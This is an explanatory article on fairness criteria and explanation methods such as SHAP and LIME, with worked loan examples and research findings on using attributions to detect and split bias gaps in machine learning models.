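# Fairness methods and explainable AI: what explanations add to bias analysis, and why they are unstable

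## Fairness measures and explanation methods

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning research that studies how to define, measure and reduce discrimination by automated decision systems. Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch that develops methods for showing people how such systems reach their outputs. Lenders, courts, hospitals and employers use models that learn statistical patterns from past cases, and many of these models are too complex for anyone to understand by reading their internals. A fairness measure can show that a model treats two groups differently, but not which inputs produce the difference, so researchers have turned to explanation methods to identify those inputs.

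A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law restricts discrimination or which people consider a wrong basis for a decision. US law recognises race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among others, according to *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. Deleting the attribute from the data before training often fails to prevent discrimination, because other inputs, called proxies, carry the same information. A postcode, for example, may reveal a good deal about race. Even weak proxies can be informative when combined. In the textbook's example, visits to pinterest.com had only a small correlation with being female in the United States, but a browsing history holds many such signals, and together they can identify a person's gender far more accurately. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*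 (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls these signals "redundant encodings". A model trained without the protected attribute can use them to compute essentially the same function as a model trained with it.

### Three fairness criteria on one example

Suppose 200 people apply for a loan, 100 from each of two ethnic groups, and a model approves or refuses each one. The counts below are invented, and they include whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which no real lender knows.

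| | Would repay | Of these, approved | Would default | Of these, approved | All approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60 | 48 | 40 | 12 | 60 of 100 |
| Group 2 | 40 | 28 | 60 | 12 | 40 of 100 |

Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval, $Y=1$ for an applicant who would repay, and $G$ for the applicant's group. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=2)$$

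Here the rates are 60% and 40%, so the fairness gap (the difference between two groups in any outcome measure) is 20 percentage points. Some researchers instead use the ratio of the rates, which is 0.67 here, and object when it falls below 0.8, a threshold they take from the "80% rule" in the American legal literature.

Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay. It requires equal true positive rates, where the true positive rate is the share of good applicants whom the model approves:

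$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=2)$$

The model approves 48 of the 60 good applicants in group 1, or 80%, and 28 of the 40 in group 2, or 70%. The gap is 10 points, half the gap in approval rates.

Equalized odds adds a condition on the people who would default. The false positive rate, the share of them whom the model approves by mistake, must also match:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=2), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

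The false positive rate is 30% (12 of 40) in group 1 and 20% (12 of 60) in group 2. The model therefore misses equalized odds by 10 points on both the true and false positive rates. Both gaps favour group 1, whose good and bad applicants both get loans more often than their counterparts in group 2.

### Why the criteria conflict

The groups in the example have different base rates: 60% of group 1 would repay, but only 40% of group 2. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who would repay. It would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds but violate demographic parity, because it would approve 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Hardt and colleagues consider this a flaw in demographic parity, since a predictor that is always right can hardly be discriminatory. They also object that a lender can satisfy demographic parity while choosing carefully among applicants in one group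 and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without ill will when the lender has little data on one group.

The conflict does not depend on perfect prediction. Let $t$ be the true positive rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $p$ a group's base rate. The group's approval rate is then $tp + f(1-p)$. If $t$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, as equalized odds requires, the approval rates differ by

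$$(t-f)(p_1-p_2)$$

This is zero only when the base rates are equal or when $t=f$, in which case the model approves good and bad applicants equally often and is useless. Suppose the lender raises group 2's approval rates to those of group 1, 80% for good applicants and 30% for bad ones. It now approves 32 good applicants and 18 bad ones, 50 in all, and the approval gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. But the change widens the gap in repayment rates among approved applicants. In group 1, 80% of them repay (48 of 60). In group 2, the share falls from 70% (28 of 40) to 64% (32 of 50), so the gap grows from 10 points to 16.

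In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a general result of this kind about three conditions for models that output a probability rather than a yes or no. Calibration within groups means that in each group, for example, about 70% of the people given a score of 70% turn out positive. Balance for the positive class means that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class is the same condition for people who turn out negative. All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Approximate versions of all three require approximately perfect prediction or approximately equal base rates.

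The theorem explains much of the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Its critics showed that Black defendants were wrongly rated as high risk more often than white defendants, and its defenders replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings can be true of the same tool. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend how to resolve the trade-off, and they note that it also applies to human decision-makers. Anyone who reports a fairness gap has therefore chosen one criterion, and the same model may pass or fail others.

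### Outcomes and procedure

All of these criteria concern outcome fairness, which *Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues, 2025) calls distributive fairness. Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made. Judging it means examining the inputs and asking, for example, whether a feature reflects a voluntary choice, whether the lender measures it reliably, whether using it invades privacy and whether it has a causal link to the outcome. Reasonable people will disagree on some of these questions.

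Hardt and colleagues call their own criteria "oblivious" because anyone can compute them from the predictions, the true outcomes and the group labels, without seeing the features or the form of the model. This is convenient when a lender keeps its model secret, but it also means the criteria cannot show how the model reaches its predictions. Two lenders could each produce the exact counts in the table, one by scoring applicants on income and debts and the other by relying on postcode, and every gap computed above would be identical. Hardt and colleagues proved a version of this point by constructing cases that no oblivious test can tell apart, although the dependencies among the variables differ and the verdicts on fairness arguably should too.

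A model's decision procedure can also be unequal even when its outcomes are equal. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. This difference would matter if either applicant's circumstances changed.

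### What explanation methods produce

Some models are simple enough to need no separate explanation, such as a short scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments. For more complex models, developers use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of the model's behaviour after training. Many of these methods work on any model because they only submit inputs and observe outputs. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the refusal of one applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour overall. The two can differ because a feature that matters little on average may determine a particular decision. To compare groups, auditors often average local explanations over each group's members.

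The most common kind of local explanation is an attribution, a number assigned to an input feature for its contribution to the model's output. For a loan score, an attribution method might assign +25 to income and −10 to debt.

### Shapley values and SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of attribution methods based on the Shapley value. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. It measures how much the output changes when a feature is added to a set of other features, then averages that change over all such sets.

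Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, let $S$ be a set of features that leaves out feature $i$, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are "present". The attribution to feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is a weight equal to the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when features are added one at a time in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average change from adding feature $i$.

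Two features are enough to do this by hand. Take a model that starts every applicant at 50 points, adds 20 for an income above £35,000, adds 10 for a postcode in the north of the city, and adds another 10 if both hold. An applicant with a high income and a northern postcode scores 90. To explain the score, the method needs a baseline for comparison: here, an applicant with a lower income and a southern postcode, who scores 50. A feature is present when it takes the applicant's value and absent when it takes the baseline's. That gives four outputs:

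- neither feature present: 50
- income only: 70
- postcode only: 60
- both: 90

With two features, each weight is one half. Income adds 20 points if it arrives first (from 50 to 70) and 30 if it arrives second (from 60 to 90), so its attribution is $\tfrac12 \cdot 20 + \tfrac12 \cdot 30 = 25$. Postcode adds 10 if it arrives first and 20 if it arrives second, so its attribution is 15. Each attribution includes half of the 10-point bonus that appears only when both features are present.

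The attributions sum to 40, which is the applicant's output of 90 minus the baseline's 50. This is the efficiency property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, and it holds for any model and any number of features. For any single order of adding the features, the changes in output sum to the final output minus the baseline output, and averaging over orders doesn't change this total.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that has efficiency and three further properties: interchangeable players receive equal shares, a player who never changes anything receives nothing, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares. Lundberg and Lee gave a parallel result for explanations that are sums of feature effects. But these results give a unique answer only after someone has decided what $v(S)$ means. If the baseline applicant above had a high income and a southern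 postcode, scoring 70, then income would receive 0 and postcode 20, even though the model, the applicant and the formula are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make this point with the product of two inputs and conclude that each answer is valid for its own baseline.

SHAP software usually compares a case with many reference cases, called the background data, and averages the results. This still leaves a choice of how to fill in absent features. One option is to draw their values from the background data regardless of the present features, which may create unrealistic applicants, such as a retired 20-year-old. The other is to use values typical of people who share the present features. If high earners mostly live in the north and the model favours northern postcodes, a high income then raises the expected score partly through postcode. The two approaches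 agree only when the features are statistically independent, which they rarely are in lending data.

For a linear model with independent features, the attribution to a feature is simply its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, $w_i(x_i - E(x_i))$. If each extra £1,000 of income is worth 2 points, an applicant who earns £5,000 more than average receives +10 for income. Other models take more computation because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features. With more features, the software estimates attributions by sampling, unless the model consists of decision trees, for which a faster exact algorithm exists.

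### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, takes a different route to the same kind of output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that even a complicated model may look simple close to a single case, as a curve looks straight under magnification. LIME therefore fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near that case. It looks for the explanation

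$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the complex model, $g$ is a candidate from a family $\mathcal{G}$ of simple models, $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, and $L$ is the error that $g$ makes in imitating $f$ near the case $x$. For linear explanations the error is a weighted sum of squares:

$$L = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

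The sum runs over altered copies $z$ of the case, and $z'$ is a simplified description of each copy that records which features are still present. $D$ is a distance, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall as copies become less like the original.

LIME perturbs the case by making copies with some features switched off or changed, then queries the model for its output on each copy. It weights each copy by closeness to the original and fits a linear model to the weighted results. The linear model keeps only a handful of features so that a person can read it, and its coefficients are the attributions.

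The applicant in the SHAP example has only four possible copies, so LIME can use them all instead of sampling. Suppose the weight halves with every feature changed, so that the unchanged applicant has weight 1, each copy with one change has weight one half, and the copy with both changes has weight one quarter. The best-fitting linear model then gives income a coefficient of 26.7 and postcode 16.7. These are close to the SHAP values of 25 and 15, but they lack the efficiency property because they sum to 43.3, while the true difference is 40. The fitted model also gives the applicant a score of 88.9, while the loan model gives 90. Lundberg and Lee showed that the regression returns exact Shapley values if a particular set of weights replaces LIME's, and one popular version of SHAP uses this method.

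A local explanation can reveal a flaw that a classifier's accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on held-out data. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in posts about atheism.

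### Gradients and counterfactuals

Gradient attributions suit neural networks, whose output changes smoothly enough with the inputs for calculus to apply. The simplest of them takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input, that is, how much the output would move for a tiny change in that input. This can mislead when the output has levelled off. For the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the derivative at $x=1$ is only 0.034, so an input responsible for the entire rise looks irrelevant. Integrated Gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the case $x$ and multiplies by the distance travelled:

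$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, this gives the full 0.993. Like Shapley values, these attributions sum to the output minus the baseline output and depend on the choice of baseline.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to a case's inputs that would change the decision, instead of attributions. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the idea for people affected by automated decisions. In its example, an applicant was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. The method searches for an altered case $x'$ that minimises $\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$, where $y'$ is the desired output, $d$ is the size of the change and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to reaching $y'$. In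 the two-feature loan model, suppose approval takes 65 points and the applicant with a lower income and a southern postcode has 50. A higher income alone would bring her to 70, enough for approval, while moving north alone would bring her only to 60. A case may have several such changes, and the smallest may be one that the person cannot make, so Wachter and colleagues recommend offering a varied set.

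### Three standards for an explanation

Researchers judge explanations by their fidelity, faithfulness and stability, though the first two terms overlap in ordinary use and Ribeiro and colleagues treat them as nearly the same thing. Fidelity is how closely a simple explanation model reproduces the outputs of the model it explains, as with LIME's 88.9 against a true 90. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model uses to decide. High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, since a simple model that relies on postcode can closely imitate a complex one that relies on race. Stability is how little an explanation changes when something irrelevant changes, such as the random numbers LIME uses to make its altered copies.

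## Why combine the two

Official statements of principle usually ask for explanations and fairness together. Of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability, 26 also address fairness, according to *Beyond XAI* (2023). The research, however, grew up in two largely separate fields, as Popoola and Sheppard note, and papers that join them often leave their reasoning unstated. Written out, the case for using explanations to find and reduce bias has six premises:

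1. A fairness gap does not show how the model produces it.
2. An explanation shows which inputs the model uses.
3. Which inputs a model uses bears on whether it is fair.
4. Anyone who repeated the explanation would get the same result.
5. The explanation is equally accurate for every group.
6. People who see the explanation judge the model's fairness better.

The premise about gaps is secure, as the earlier example of two lenders with identical approval counts showed. The premise that explanations show what a model uses is a claim about faithfulness, and there is some evidence that explanations help in practice. In tests on hate speech detectors, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that several attribution methods identified biased predictions well. Repeatability is more doubtful. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) warns that two auditors who train the same kind of model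 on the same data, but with different random seeds, may disagree about whether the model relies on a protected attribute. Explanations can also be less accurate for some groups than for others, and studies of whether they improve people's judgement have had mixed results.

Different uses of explanations have different requirements. A developer who treats an attribution as a hint, then checks it by changing the input and rerunning the model, can tolerate some instability. A regulator who compares attributions between men and women needs them to be equally accurate for both groups, and a bank that sends explanations to refused applicants needs those applicants to understand them. All of these uses assume that a model's inputs are relevant to its fairness, since otherwise even a perfect explanation would not help assess it.

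### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) examined how researchers argue that explainable AI benefits fairness. They narrowed 1,003 records to 122 papers, expanded the set to 175 by following citations, and grouped the papers' claims into seven recurring ones. "Formal fairness" here means any criterion with a mathematical definition, such as demographic parity.

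| Claim | Main criticism |
|---|---|
| Explanations help achieve fairness in general | Ideas of fairness conflict, and people can understand a model fully and still find it unfair |
| They let people report on formal fairness | Low importance for a protected attribute does not guarantee equal outcomes |
| They let people find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on a chosen definition of fairness and often on causal assumptions |
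| They let people reduce unfairness | Suppressing a protected attribute leaves its proxies in place and can make predictions worse for minorities |
| They inform people's judgement of fairness | Companies choose which explanation to give, and gain by choosing one that looks harmless |
| They make people see a system as fairer | People tend to call a decision fair when it goes their way, so the aim should be perceptions that match the facts |
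| They let people apply their own standards of fairness | Popular methods do not give human overseers the information they need to correct unfair outcomes |

Deck and colleagues have three general complaints about the claims they survey. Many are too vague, such as the claim that a system can't be fair unless people understand it. Anyone can compare approval rates without understanding the model. Many equate any reliance on a protected attribute with unfairness but give no moral argument for this. Some researchers also expect too much of the methods. They hope LIME and SHAP will help people make outcomes more equal, but these methods only indicate whether a model uses a protected attribute. The survey covers papers found up to September 2022 and assesses their arguments without running new tests of the methods.

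*Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle* (Deck, Schomäcker et al., 2024) matches eight aims to the stages at which developers can pursue them. It attempts to meet a request that several of the same researchers made in an earlier paper, which asked researchers to specify which method they mean, which kind of fairness, how the method produces it, and who benefits. While planning a system, developers decide what fairness should mean for it. While collecting and analysing data, they look for errors and under-represented groups, and while building and evaluating the model, they test it against formal fairness criteria. From evaluation onwards, they can find out whether the people affected perceive the system as fair. Once it is in use, they can support human overseers, help people contest or change their outcomes, and monitor long-term effects. The remaining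 aim, telling people the truth about all of this, applies at every stage.

The paper uses "explanation" to mean anything that helps people understand a system, including documentation of the training data and simple statistics. Many of the benefits it lists depend on this broad definition. In its worked example, COMPAS, the developer could have compared error rates by race before release, checked whether heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods had affected the arrest records, and told judges about the system's limits. It could also have told defendants which factors raised their scores, so that they could dispute a score or try to lower it. Only this last step clearly calls for methods such as SHAP or counterfactual explanations.

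### A model that ignores race and a model that uses sex

The survey's most specific criticism is of the premise that a model's inputs bear on its fairness. It argues that low importance for a protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes between groups.

A model can approve ethnic groups at very different rates even when SHAP attributes nothing to race. For example, a lender's model might receive each applicant's race but ignore it, approving everyone with a northern postcode and refusing everyone else. If the city has two ethnic groups of equal size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other live in the north, the approval rates are 80% and 20%. If SHAP draws absent values from the background data regardless of the present features, race receives an attribution of exactly zero for every applicant. For an approved applicant, postcode receives the whole difference between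 her approval (1) and the average approval rate (0.5).

The result changes if SHAP fills in absent features with values typical of people who share the present ones. For a northern applicant from the first group, knowing her race alone raises the expected approval rate from 0.5 to 0.8. Once her postcode is known, her race adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives race 0.15 and postcode 0.35. This version of SHAP therefore measures whether race carries information about the model's output, while the other measures whether changing an applicant's race would change that output. *Null importance* (2026) generalises this by treating fairness criteria as different senses in which a protected attribute can be irrelevant. Demographic parity requires that predictions have no statistical association with race, while counterfactual fairness requires that an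 intervention on race would not affect them. An auditor who reports that race has no importance therefore has to say which sense they mean.

Removing the proxies as well is difficult. Institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, but *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) finds no clear way to set thresholds between these categories that work for all demographic groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that nearly every commonly used variable correlates somewhat with a protected attribute. Even a strongly correlated variable may be acceptable to use, such as education in a hiring decision.

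A model does not need to give sex low importance to be fair either, because it may use sex to correct a test that underrates women. The SAT, an American college admissions test, slightly underrates women. Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, studied 223,858 students at 171 institutions. When they predicted first-year grades from SAT scores with the same formula for both sexes, women on average earned 0.12 grade points more than predicted and men earned 0.16 fewer. Adding high school grades to the formula reduced the errors to 0.09 and 0.11, and the researchers consider the errors minor.

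Suppose a college admits anyone with a predicted grade of at least 3.0, and a formula based on SAT scores predicts 2.95 for both a woman and a man. A model that also uses sex could add 0.12 to her prediction and subtract 0.16 from his, giving 3.07 and 2.79. The woman would now be admitted, and the model's predictions are more accurate on average for both sexes. But with the man as the baseline, SHAP attributes 0.28 of the woman's predicted grade to her sex. An auditor who checked only for reliance on protected attributes would therefore prefer the SAT formula, even though it underpredicts women's grades on average.

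Corbett-Davies and Goel found a larger error of this kind in COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. A woman with a seven posed about the same risk as a man with a five, and the difference persisted across the range of scores. A judge who followed the scores would detain some women while releasing men who posed a higher risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason, and its Supreme Court accepted the practice in 2016 because it makes the predictions more accurate.

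This argument is harder to apply to race. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white people who commit the same offence often have different chances of arrest, particularly for minor drug crimes. In a model trained on arrest records, race may therefore be predictive partly because it predicts policing. The attribution to race could be as large as the attribution to sex, and the gain in measured accuracy just as real, but using race would carry the bias in the records into new decisions. People also seem to treat the two attributes differently. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on how people compare defendants and concluded that judgements of similarity should take account of age and sex but ignore race.

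So the premise holds only in a weaker form. The inputs a model uses bear on its fairness once someone has given a reason to think that using them is right or wrong, and attributions cannot supply that reason. Attributions also cover only part of what people mean by a fair procedure. The survey by Deck and colleagues cites six components that Leventhal listed in 1980: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias and correctability. Explanations may help to suppress bias, but a decision is correctable only if people can appeal against it.

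### Small attributions and large gaps

A feature can have a low attribution even when the model's predictions show a large fairness gap for it. In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) describe a tool that runs inside a code editor. It trains a small neural network on a dataset, measures fairness gaps in the network's predictions, and applies SHAP and LIME. They tested it on Adult, which has 32,561 records from a 1994 US census database and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Education had a SHAP importance of 0.891, age 0.690 and race only 0.010. Yet the demographic parity ratio for race was 0.564, far below the usual threshold of 0.8.

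Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race affects the predictions indirectly, through correlated proxies, but they did not test this. Some version of this is probably right, because if race itself barely changes the output, the gap must come almost entirely from other inputs whose values differ between racial groups. It is less clear that the gap means the model discriminates. In the Adult data, 25.4% of white people and 15.3% of others earn over $50,000 (Barach, 2026, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*). The ratio is 0.60, so even a perfect model would fall well short of 0.8. The figure of 0.564 is also imprecise, because the tool measured it on 500 people, of whom only about 70 would be non-white if the sample matched the full dataset.

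Even so, the two numbers are more useful together. An auditor with only the SHAP values might have cleared the model of racial bias, while one with only the ratio might have recommended removing race from the inputs, which would have changed very little.

Attributions can also mislead about individual decisions. Barach trained a logistic regression on the Adult dataset to stand in for hiring software, treating a prediction of high income as a decision to advance the applicant. Its inputs included sex, race and whether the person was over forty. The audit reset those three inputs to the values of the advantaged groups and scored each person again. The decision flipped in 8.0% of cases, meaning that the protected attributes had determined it.

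Barach then tested how well several simpler or more general signals could identify the flipped decisions, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen flipped decision above a randomly chosen unflipped one, so random ranking scores 0.5.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Size of the change in score after resetting | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the decision threshold | 0.883 |
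| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected attributes' share of total attribution | 0.265 |

The share of attribution did worse than chance because it doesn't take the threshold into account. Suppose applicants need 50 points to pass. One scores 10, and protected attributes account for 8 of the 10 points of attribution in her explanation, or 80%. Resetting those attributes raises her score to 18, and she still fails. Another scores 48, and protected attributes account for 3 of 30 points, or 10%. Resetting them raises her score to 51, and she passes. The share ranks the first applicant as the clearer case of bias, although only the second failed because of her protected attributes.

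The winning signal's 0.963 is less impressive than it looks, since the definition of a flip uses the same rescoring. The failure of the share is more informative, though it comes from one model that Barach built for the purpose and reflects a flaw in the summary more than in the attributions. For a linear score, the SHAP values of the protected attributes, measured against the advantaged baseline, add up to exactly the change in score, so an auditor could recover the flipped decisions by comparing that sum with each applicant's distance from the threshold.

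Correcting the flipped decisions raised the ratio of women's to men's rates of advancement from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining gap to inputs that the audit had classed as merit, such as education and weekly hours, because they are correlated with the protected attributes.

### Bias in the system and bias in society

The right response to such a remainder depends on whether the bias is socio-technical or societal, a distinction that Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, take from the mathematician Paola Lopez. Socio-technical bias arises when inequality distorts the data, so that the system misrepresents the people it judges. Societal bias arises when the data accurately record an unjust reality. Lopez distinguishes both from technical bias, which has nothing to do with inequality. An example is the error from using job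 market data from before the COVID pandemic to make predictions after it.

Lopez's example is a system that Austria's public employment service designed to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. It gave lower scores to women, people with care responsibilities and citizens of non-European countries. Women did have lower chances in the Austrian labour market, so on Lopez's account this was societal bias. The harm came from the service using the predictions to reserve its support for people with medium chances, which meant that a disadvantaged person with an accurate low score could be denied help. Lopez argues that the same predictions could instead be used to expose the inequality and make it a political issue.

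Fahimi and colleagues apply the distinction to explanations by first asking whether an explanation reveals that the system relies on an identity category, such as gender, or on a proxy for one. If it does, they ask whether that use deviates from reality and, if so, whether structural inequality is the cause. They work through two fictional cases, both using SHAP.

In the first, a technology company rejects a job applicant and lists its three main reasons: less than three years' experience in the sector, attendance at an all-female college, and no experience of coding in Java. The college is an obvious proxy for gender, and the model may have learned to penalise it because past CVs came mostly from men. Fahimi and colleagues classify this as socio-technical bias. The company can fix it, for example by adding synthetic CVs to balance the training data. The applicant can also use the explanation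 in court. Under EU law, it may help establish a presumption of discrimination, which the company would have to rebut.

In the second case, a bank refuses a loan partly because the applicant has no real estate loan. This too can be a proxy for gender, since past discrimination has left women with less property than men. But the bank may lawfully use this information, and it helps predict repayment. The diagnosis is societal bias, and Fahimi and colleagues conclude that the remedy lies outside the system, in changing who owns property.

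In both cases, SHAP produces a short list of influential features. The diagnoses differ because of outside knowledge about discrimination law and the history of property ownership. A refused borrower who lacked that knowledge might not recognise the real estate loan as a proxy.

Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of bias are also hard to distinguish. The company's past CVs may accurately reflect an industry that employs few women, which would make the bias societal. The researchers class it as socio-technical because they measure "reality" partly by what anti-discrimination law requires. The same explanation could therefore lead to a different diagnosis in a country with different laws.

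A bank can still act when the diagnosis is societal bias. Fahimi and colleagues say that an organisation may decide not to use such a system at all. They also describe a feedback loop in which people who already own assets find it easier to borrow, and so to acquire more. A lender could weaken that loop by changing its rules. Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly suggest that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. Such a policy would use the protected attribute openly, and an attribution method would report that reliance.

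## Splitting a fairness gap among input features

An attribution explains a single score, while a fairness gap is the difference between two groups' averages. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari computed SHAP values for the Adult data, which showed that race itself mattered little but did not show which other inputs produced the gap between racial groups. Because SHAP values add up to the score they explain, an auditor can divide the gap into one share for each feature.

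### The gap identity

For an applicant $x$, SHAP divides the score $f(x)$ into a baseline output $\phi_0$ and one attribution for each of the $d$ features:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(x)$$

Average both sides over the members of group 1, do the same for group 2, and subtract. If both groups' explanations use the same background data, $\phi_0$ cancels, which leaves

$$\bar f_1 - \bar f_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\bar\phi_{i,1}-\bar\phi_{i,2}\right)$$

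where a bar marks an average over a group. The gap in average score is the sum of the differences in average attribution, and each difference is one feature's share of the gap. If group 1 has the higher average score, a positive share widens the gap and a negative share narrows it.

The table gives the SHAP values for the earlier two-feature loan model, with a low-income southern applicant as the baseline. It also gives invented applicant counts for two groups of 100.

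| Applicant | Score | Income attribution | Postcode attribution | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, north | 90 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 10 |
| High income, south | 70 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Low income, north | 60 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Low income, south | 50 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Group 1 averages 72 points, made up of the baseline of 50, 14 for income and 8 for postcode. Group 2 averages 63, made up of the same baseline, 10.5 for income and 2.5 for postcode. Income accounts for 3.5 points of the 9-point gap and postcode for 5.5. Postcode has the larger share, even though a high income is worth more points, because the groups differ more in where they live (60% against 20% in the north) than in income (60% against 50% with a high income).

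Postcode accounts for most of the gap in scores, but its share falls to zero if the auditor explains approvals instead. With the same pass mark of 65 points, high earners pass and low earners fail wherever they live, so postcode never affects a decision. The model approves 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 2, and income accounts for all 10 percentage points of that gap.

The identity also extends to error rates when the attributions explain decisions. The shares sum to the gap in true positive rates if the auditor averages the attributions only over people who would repay, and to the gap in false positive rates if the auditor averages them only over people who would default. One objection is that SHAP alters people's inputs to compute attributions, and Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022) point out in *FairCanary* that explaining such measures means assuming the altered copies keep the original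 person's outcome. If the method lowers the income of an applicant who would repay, she might no longer repay, but the calculation still counts her as someone who would.

### Simulated loans and census records

Lundberg's 2020 workshop paper, *Explaining Quantitative Measures of Fairness*, introduced the idea of splitting a fairness gap among input features. An article in SHAP's documentation tests it on 10,000 simulated borrowers whose true risk of default is unrelated to their sex. The article adds recording errors that affect only women, trains a model to predict default, and splits the gap in predicted risk between women and men among the model's inputs.

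| Error in the simulated data | Women's predicted risk | Features credited with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same as men's | None |
| Women's recorded income is too low | Higher | Reported income |
| Women's recorded late payments are too few | Lower | Late payments |
| Women's recorded defaults are too few | Same as men's | None |
| The same, with a shopping score that correlates with sex as an extra input | Lower | Shopping score |
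| The same again, and women's recorded job history is too short | About the same | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |

The last case is the best argument for splitting a gap. Two errors nearly cancel on average, so an ordinary fairness test finds nothing, yet women who don't shop at the store get worse scores than they should. But a feature can receive a share of the gap even when it is measured correctly. The shopping score has no measurement error in the simulation, and it receives a share only because the model uses it to reproduce the error in the default records.

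Lundberg's article suggests telling these situations apart by adding sex as an input and splitting the gap again. In the simulation, the shopping score's share moved entirely to sex, while job history kept its share. Adding sex made the gap larger, so this would be a poor model to deploy, but it helped to locate the error.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, got the same split with a different method. They multiply the model's output for each person by a weight that is positive for one group, negative for the other, and larger in magnitude for the smaller group. The weights are chosen so that the average over everyone equals the demographic parity gap. They then compute Shapley values for the weighted output. Multiplying an output by a constant multiplies its Shapley values by the same constant, so the results are identical to the differences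 in average attribution above. They also give versions for equalized odds and for conditional demographic parity, which compares only people who match on chosen variables, such as occupation.

Begley and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that predicted high income in the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute. Marital status contributed more than any other feature to the network's accuracy and was also a major contributor to the gap between men and women. They then trained the network further with a penalty for changing its output when someone's recorded sex changed. The share credited to sex fell to zero, but the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the original and retrained networks made the same prediction for more than 98% of people. The shares credited to marital status and "relationship", a feature with values such as husband and wife, grew.

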